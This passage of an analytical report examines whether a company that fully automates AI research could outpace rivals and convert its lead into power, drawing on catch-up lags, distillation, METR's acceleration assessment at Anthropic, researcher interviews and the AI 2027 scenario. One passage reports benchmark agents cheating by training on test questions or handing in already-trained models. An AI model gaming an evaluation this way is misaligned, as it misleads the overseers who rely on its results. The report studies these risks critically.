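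The count goes by model, so it exaggerates how often one company overtook another. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher in April 2026 than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had in March. Many changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later, but the uncertainty on each score is several points. Seven weeks is also close to the average interval between new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the current era, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 51 days. The leader may often have been just the company that released a model most recently.

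No company has kept a lasting lead since GPT-4. If the gaps stay similar, the first company to fully automate its research would have American rivals weeks or a few months behind it and Chinese rivals perhaps half a year behind. European companies would be further back, since *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts them 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

### How followers catch up

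Whether followers will keep catching up as they have so far depends on how they have done it, and on whether a leader with automated researchers could stop them.

Published research has helped rivals catch up. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers had published. If a leader stopped publishing, rivals would immediately lose this way of learning about its discoveries. They could still learn from each other's papers, but the leader could read those papers too. Epoch AI notes that big AI companies still follow the academic literature, and doubts that shared ideas help companies with little compute much more than those with a lot.

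Staff moves can help rivals catch up. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI. Meta hired heavily for its new AI laboratory, and in April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's best model from two months earlier. Meta also had plenty of compute, so the new staff may not fully explain the result. Staff moves can also favour the leader. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

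Rivals would learn little from departing employees if the leader employed few people. Those who had already left would know the company's earlier methods, but that knowledge would quickly lose value if AI systems kept replacing those methods with new ones.

Rivals that know something is possible can work out how to imitate it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these models, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

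Imitation doesn't require the leader's cooperation, so secrecy would hinder it less than it would hinder publication or staff moves. But the follower has to learn there is something to imitate, and the less it knows about the method, the more it has to rediscover. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests knowing about a result doesn't save a follower most of the work.

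Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

R1's distilled versions perform well but do not fully match it. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. The table shows the distilled versions' results.

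| Parameters | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion) | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| 7 billion | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 28.9% |

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) reduces the compute a follower needs, perhaps several-fold, which would offset only part of a tenfold disadvantage. The follower's model also needs to learn by trial and error, which copied answers can't fully replace. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 does worse on cyber tasks than on others.

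Distillation depends more than any other channel on the leader selling access to its best model. If the leader kept that model to itself, followers could distil only older ones.

There is no well-documented case of a company catching up by stealing a leading model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. This may mean that it hasn't happened, or that nobody has noticed or admitted it. In 2024, however, US prosecutors did charge a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

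A rival can steal from the leader even if the leader releases nothing. Theft would also become much more valuable after full automation, because a rival with enough chips could end the leader's sole possession by stealing the weights. The rival might have to steal again as the leader's systems improved.

The main ways rivals have caught up so far would therefore become less effective if the leader became secretive and needed few people. Rivals could still imitate the leader, steal from it, or make the same discoveries independently.

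### Pushing the frontier and catching up

Matching a capability that another company already has often takes much less compute than reaching it first. Catching up is easier because others have already found out which ideas work, and because distillation helps only with capabilities that some model already has.

Researchers disagree about how much easier it is. Common estimates say that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3- to 6-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, puts the figure at 16- to 60-fold. The estimate matters for how long a follower needs to overcome a disadvantage in compute. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed falls g-fold a year, it reaches the leader's present level after:

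time = ln 10 ÷ ln g

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The measured lags of roughly 4 to 10 months seem to fit MIRI's estimates better, but they can't settle the dispute because followers also buy more chips every year. If a follower quadrupled its compute each year, a sixfold fall would bring it to the leader's present level in about nine months.

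Individual comparisons can also make progress look faster than it is. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model three months older, with about an eighth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall nearly 4,000-fold a year. Differences between the two companies probably explain much of the gap. DeepSeek may have used compute more efficiently all along, or Anthropic may have used some of its compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure. Such differences could considerably inflate estimates of how fast rivals catch up.

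The rate that matters for the leader is how quickly it can improve on its own best work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that human-led research inside individual companies improves efficiency about fourfold a year. This is an insider's estimate, not a measurement.

The distinction between catching up and pushing the frontier also affects the growth models. Tadepalli's estimate of software progress relies partly on the falling price of reaching a fixed test score, which measures catching up. If catching up is much easier than pushing the frontier, figures like this overstate how fast a leader's software improves. That would weaken both the case for acceleration and the case that rivals fall behind.

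### Why cheaper AI doesn't remove the leader's advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling training costs have two effects. The first, which they call the access effect, is that more companies can afford what only the leader could afford before, which could erode its lead. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so almost anyone could do it. The second, the performance effect, is that every company, including the leader, can get more from its existing budget.

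Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million, and better methods quadruple what each dollar buys every year. After about 20 months, the follower can build what the leader built at the start, but by then the leader's billion dollars buys ten times as much as it did. The follower keeps matching the leader's old capabilities, but it stays 20 months behind and has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

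How much the leader gains from this depends on what the extra performance is worth. Some abilities appear only above a certain level of performance, and the largest investor may have them to itself until costs fall further. Full automation of research could be one of them. Performance can also reach a ceiling beyond which more compute adds little of use, as happened with recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Followers catch up when this happens, though the leader may still keep its customers. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a small advantage can be worth a lot.

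The basic argument assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. But Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their discoveries secret, both of which widen the gap. Their model also leaves out rivals' access to other companies' models through open releases and distillation, which narrows the gap.

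### Models that outsiders can't see

Measured lags start when a company releases a model, but the company has the model earlier than that. The lead inside the companies is:

actual lead = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays between training and release are not new, and report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Mythos, which they treat as the model behind Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, but they had to assume when its training ended. If a follower released its models as soon as they were trained, a 114-day delay would turn a public lag of four months into an actual lead of nearly eight. But followers also test their models before release, and outsiders don't know for how long, so the actual lead could be shorter.

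A company may also never release a model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by a model that the public couldn't use. Many included proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI said the others might contain errors. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and give it no score. A capability index that covers only tested models can't show how far ahead such systems are, so the public lag could stay at four months while the real lag grew.

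The 722 manuscripts are evidence that OpenAI had a system better at mathematics than any it was selling. They don't show how far ahead OpenAI was of its rivals, which may have had unreleased models of their own. They do show that a leader can release some information without helping its rivals much. Rivals now know that an AI system can produce this work, which gives them a reason to try to match it. But at 20,000 tokens each, the manuscripts would total only about 14 million tokens, less than half a percent of what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and finished papers leave out most of the reasoning that led to them.

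Full automation could lead companies to withhold models more often, since a company that expected its internal model to produce a much better one within weeks would have less reason to sell access to it.

### Whether a few months would be enough

Even if followers stayed four months behind, the leader's capability lead would widen during an acceleration, as in the example of the delayed follower. Rivals would be safe only if the leader couldn't do anything decisive within those four months. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same tools. During an acceleration, a leader could use that time to turn its tools against rivals who had nothing comparable.

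A steady lag would also be hard to maintain. Followers have kept up partly because they could learn from the leader's releases. If they had no such help and continued at today's pace, while the leader went ten times as fast, the gap would grow by nine months of progress every month. Starting four months behind, a follower would be 58 months behind after half a year, by its own pace of work. Even MIRI's highest estimate of the speed of catching up wouldn't be enough. A 60-fold fall in compute is about six doublings of efficiency a year, while ten times the recent rate of software progress would be about 27. (A leader moving that fast would leave more for followers to copy, so today's catch-up rates might be too low a guide, but only if they could see what it was doing.)

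Followers would do much better if they automated their own research soon after the leader. The historical lags give some reason to expect this, because a rival a few months behind would probably have automated most of its research by the time the leader finished. It would only need to complete the last steps with its own methods and chips, without copying anything the leader discovered afterwards. The last few months before full automation therefore matter more than anything the leader could hide later.

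A rival that is behind isn't necessarily defenceless, either. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by 6 to 7 months in Epoch AI's cyber tests. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model had used public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

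## How near any company is to full automation

A rival that had automated most of its own research could soon end the leader's sole possession of fully automated AI research. By November 2026, the leading companies still described humans as essential to their research. Anthropic had found no part of its work that its Claude models did with full autonomy, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. But AI does far more of the work than it did a year earlier, and outside evaluators have found signs that it is speeding up progress at Anthropic.

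### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, such as Slack messages, from July 2026.
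2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model gave each kind of task an automation level.

Anthropic then weighted the categories by the staff time they take. The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human help.

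Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and reached level 5 on none of it.

The 26% figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. Roughly two thirds of the work is at level 3, so a slightly more generous reading of "most of the task" could raise the figure a lot, and a stricter one could lower it. Anthropic used its own models as raters, and nobody outside the company has published a check of their ratings.

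Even a score of 100% on this index wouldn't mean full automation. At level 4, a human still sets the task and supervises the result, and removing that person might well slow the work. The weights could also become a problem if Anthropic keeps updating them. A task that Claude took over completely would need almost no staff time, so it would nearly drop out of the index, and the tasks people still did would count for more.

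### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's researchers use agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total running time was less than the human staff's. These figures don't measure how useful the work was, since an hour an agent spends on a fruitless approach counts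 as much as any other.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks and tasks the classifier couldn't judge, so it doesn't measure how often an agent can finish tasks of this length alone.

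OpenAI classified its agents' text output by type of research work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown notably. High-level planning is still a very small share of the text. That share would be small even if agents did all the planning, because planning takes fewer words than programming, but OpenAI also says that people still judge which ideas to pursue.

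Google has given a less specific account. It said that AI is used in "almost all work" involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote from a METR report. OpenAI told METR something similar about its own staff. These statements show that AI use is widespread at both companies, but a researcher who asks a chatbot for comments on an idea and one who hands over an entire project would both count as users.

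### Tests of engineering and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model-building into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Tests designed in advance show how well AI does at each more clearly than usage figures do, and AI does much better at engineering than at research.

PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a piece of AI research from start to finish. An agent gets a raw language model, one graphics chip and ten hours to train the model to do well on a particular test, using whatever method it chooses. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, against 51.1% for the versions released by the models' own developers. The comparison is hard on the agents because the developers had far more time and computing power, and newer agents would probably do better. Agents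 did beat the developers on some narrow targets. They also sometimes cheated, for example by training on the test questions or handing in a model that someone else had already trained. This is a problem for automation because someone has to check the agents' work.

When success is easy to score, agents can already beat people. In an alignment experiment at Anthropic in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A strong model trained this way usually learns less than it would from correct answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of that gap, while human researchers closed 23%. The agents could try an idea, look at the score and try again, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, which may be the harder part of most alignment research.

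Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers might be overly critical of a rival version of their own work. Still, the agents failed even though humans had already found worthwhile research questions for them.

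Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI, in some situations, predicted which research ideas would work more accurately than experts did. Anthropic's models improved from 51% to 64% on a test of choosing the next step in a research project, according to The Next Web. An automated system has also produced a paper, from idea to finished text, that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops generally have lower standards than the main conferences.

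Deciding which problems deserve a company's time and chips is harder than choosing between possible next steps. Anthropic calls this ability "research taste", and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes it as the one gap that keeps humans involved. Engineering may be another gap, since Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

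### Why more automation may bring little speed

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's 26% could speed up research. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The work in which Claude only collaborates could matter more. If AI halved the time needed for nine tenths of the work, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. A company could therefore speed up considerably while AI led very little of its research, and the share that AI leads could rise quickly without much effect on speed.

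Figures for code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of its code by May 2026, and that it was producing eight times as much code as before. The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear. Human code review became the bottleneck, and Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then by Amdahl's law they could complete at most twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Perhaps researchers now test many ideas in code that they would once have discarded after some thought. If they find good ideas only about as often as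 before, most of the extra code saves them a little thinking and adds little to progress. Kwa presents his assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher has also risen, reaching a record in August 2026. But the company's compute has grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Compute still seems to be scarce. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons, and the number of chips used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved chips to experiments with other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other experiments waiting, so extra automated researchers might mostly have added to the experiments waiting for chips.

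### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

The best way to tell whether automation speeds up research is to measure how quickly the models improve. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. A more thorough assessment two months later found an acceleration close to twofold.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on METR's work with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, which included access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On Anthropic's version of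 the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards METR's figure of 1.9 times. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rise within weeks therefore mostly reflects better data, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

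The data for public models alone are less conclusive because they also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with little other change in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the analyst assumes the trend changed. If it changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this figure rests on a jump over just two months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three newer unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. These models make a single lucky jump less plausible as an explanation.

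METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping people, with little from fully autonomous work so far. That fits Anthropic's index, in which Claude collaborates on far more work than it leads.

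### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions. METR added that its previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

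One can compare the two kinds of evidence by asking how much faster labour must become to double overall progress. When Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a labour speed-up of about 40-fold and concludes that the figure is far too high. The post guesses about fivefold instead, and estimates that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would imply about eightfold. The table extends each figure to other speed-ups by assuming that progress rises with a fixed power of labour speed.

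| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Pace of progress if staff are 4 times as fast | If staff are 12 times as fast | Labour speed-up that would explain a 1.7-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 times |
| 8 times | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 times |
| 40 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 17 times |

If Anthropic's conversion is right, the 12-fold claim is roughly consistent with METR's estimate. Labour has then already become much more plentiful with little effect on progress, so full automation would hit a severe bottleneck. If Redwood's guess is right, staff are probably only three or four times as fast and considerably overestimate their gains, so there is still a lot of speed to gain.

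### How reliable the estimate is

METR relied on Anthropic's capability index, which covers tasks whose results are easy to check. AI may be improving faster at these tasks than at research as a whole. The earlier pace used as the baseline may also have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

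METR is somewhat independent of Anthropic, since it doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

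METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A single doubling of the pace doesn't mean an explosion has started. Anthropic's staff and supply of chips have also been growing, and progress might fade if that growth stopped. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) includes a rough calculation that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

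In the standard growth equation, if a company's staff and chips stay fixed, each doubling of software efficiency makes further improvements harder to find. The pace of improvement holds steady only if that doubling also multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/r), which is a 64% increase at r = 1.4. With full automation, research effort would double, which is more than enough. With partial automation, the increase depends on how much of the research effort comes from AI.

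OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday can serve as an example. Let v be the value of an agent-workday compared with a researcher's, and suppose that the two kinds of work simply add up. If the same chips could then run twice as many agents, total effort would rise by this factor:

(1 + 6.2v) ÷ (1 + 3.1v)

At v = 0.1, that is only a 24% rise, because humans still do most of the useful work. The table shows how large v must be for the feedback to sustain itself.

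| Returns to research effort (r) | Rise in effort needed per doubling of software | Value an agent-workday needs, relative to a researcher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 1.4 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 1.9 | 44% | 0.25 |

With the middle value of r, an agent would have to be worth more than half a researcher. Agents in August 2026 seem to have fallen short of that, since they often needed help with half-day tasks and did almost none of the planning. With r = 1.9, a quarter of a researcher would be enough, and OpenAI's agents might have been close. With r = 1.07, agents would have to be better than the staff.

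This simple calculation leaves out two opposing effects. Better software makes agents more capable as well as cheaper to run, so v rises over time. But agents can't fully replace people in the tasks they do badly, and extra agents need chips for their experiments, so doubling their number would add less than the formula implies. The example mainly shows that feedback could become self-sustaining well before full automation, as in Tadepalli's model, and that uncertainty about r makes it hard to tell when. METR's May review criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking a related possibility, that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

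### One company ahead or several abreast

The published figures can't show which developer has automated the most. Anthropic measures how much work AI leads, weighted by staff time, while OpenAI measures running time, spending and the text its agents produce, and Google's statement contains no figures.

Even measures that look alike may not be comparable. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform. Running around the clock, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day. If Anthropic had 3,000 research staff, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 30 agent-workdays for each human one, about ten times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic may use many more agents, or the two companies may count them differently. For example, one may include agents waiting for an experiment to finish.

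Anthropic has published the strongest evidence of acceleration, but that is partly because it let METR assess it. METR's assessment doesn't cover OpenAI or Google, so a similar acceleration there could have gone unmeasured. OpenAI says its own findings fit the impression of many staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't give a figure.

Comparing released models provides an indirect check. If Anthropic had improved at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while equally capable rivals continued at the old pace, it would have gained about 11 months of progress on them. Released models showed no such gap up to June 2026, when the lead was still changing hands every few weeks. This suggests that Anthropic's closest rivals had also sped up or had other advantages that made up the difference. However, the newest models behind METR's estimate were unreleased,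 and OpenAI had unreleased models too, so a gap could have opened since then without outsiders seeing it.

On this evidence, two or more American companies are more likely to be close together in automation than one is to be far ahead. The best guide to Chinese developers' automation is still how far their released models lag, though this is weak evidence of how they use AI internally. A small lead in automation could also matter more than it seems to now, because if the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is close to sustaining itself, the first company to reach that point might be only slightly more automated than the next.

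## Expert judgement and scenarios on turning a research lead into power

We have only interviews, forecasts and invented scenarios as evidence on the last step of the threshold claim, from a research lead to power. We can learn from them what informed people expect and why, but not how likely those people are to be right.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions about how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems involved, and what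 could go wrong.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth. Most participants at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs.

Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do, but those reasons don't settle which group is right. Company researchers have seen the newest systems and watched earlier objections fail, but their employers attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising such ideas risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

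The abstract of the paper lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but the counts in the body don't support that.

| Concern | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research would amplify other risks | 18 |
| Society would adapt too slowly | 17 |
| Whoever automated first would gain lasting power | 6 |
| People would lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure would outweigh safety | 3 |

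The threshold claim came up in about a quarter of the interviews. The question about risks was open-ended, so some of the other participants might have agreed with the claim if asked directly. The sample doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it does. About six in seven of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations.

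Participants also disagreed about whether companies would keep such systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. (The abstract instead says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for themselves, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

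The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce compute, and one former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of it might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten mentioned the need for revenue as a reason against secrecy. A startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, which is hard to do with a secret product.

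These answers concern AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a much lower bar than full automation. Companies already sell systems that meet that bar. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do after fully automating AI research, when secrecy would be more valuable and it might need fewer outside customers.

### Whether research skill carries over

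Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their July 2025 workshop. Participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They disagreed about how likely it was, and each side could explain away the other's evidence.

Experts could go on disagreeing about the pace of AI progress until very late, because each side can explain new evidence in its own terms. If AI struggles with something apparently simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress can see a basic lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the sceptics can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and score.

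The workshop's disagreement about other fields bears more directly on power. Toner and colleagues trace it to two properties of the automated researchers. One is sample efficiency, meaning how much data a system needs to learn a new task. A leader has excellent data on its own research but much less on missile guidance or running a factory, so a system that needed a lot of data could not learn those tasks until someone collected more. The other is how much the system depends on physical trial and error, which simulation or automated laboratories might reduce.

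Any lag before AI succeeded in other fields would give governments time to respond. Researchers could measure sample efficiency now and track whether it improves as automation advances, so this disagreement may be easier to settle than the one about an intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Few published forecasts give a date for the full automation of AI research. Most concern narrower research abilities or AI that matches people at everything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, collects several forecasts of AI that matches people at everything. They include statements by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

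| Source | Year | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal | 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues' extrapolation | 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take experts months | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Human-level AI | 2030–2035 |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | In years, if not a decade |
| Grace's survey | 2023 | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 (median) |
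| Grace's survey | 2023 | AI could take over every occupation | 2116 (median) |

OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has an interest in sounding ambitious. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizons and call their result tentative. Full automation is a stricter condition, but they think it could also happen within the next few years.

The slow forecasts are hard to compare with these. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success and is done at companies that know it well. Someone could therefore expect AI research to be automated by 2030 and everything else decades later. Grace's respondents also gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound almost the same, which suggests the wording strongly affected their answers. They answered in 2023, when AI could do far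 less research than it can now.

None of these forecasts covers whether one company would get there alone. A later date would give companies more time to catch up with a leader, but also more time to build a lead.

### *AI 2027* and the four-month window

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which all this happens within one year. In the summary Field and colleagues wrote for participants who hadn't read it, AI performs research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. It then pursues open-ended research programmes by itself, with thousands of chips and access to the internet. By the end of the year, it is improving itself faster than people can follow.

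The scenario's starting point looks about right, because OpenAI's "research intern" already fits the first stage by the company's own measurements. This only weakly supports the rest of the scenario, because the most doubtful steps come later.

In the scenario, one company fully automates its research in mid-2027 and a rival follows four months later. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that software alone has a 40% chance of producing three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. If that happened, the leader would be three years of progress ahead when its rival fully automated its own research. They compare this lead to the gap between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT. By the same estimate, slower progress is more likely than not.

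The leader would have to turn those three years of progress into power before the rival's acceleration narrowed the leader's options. How much the leader could do in four months depends on how far each route to power relies on software alone.

### Cyber and military operations

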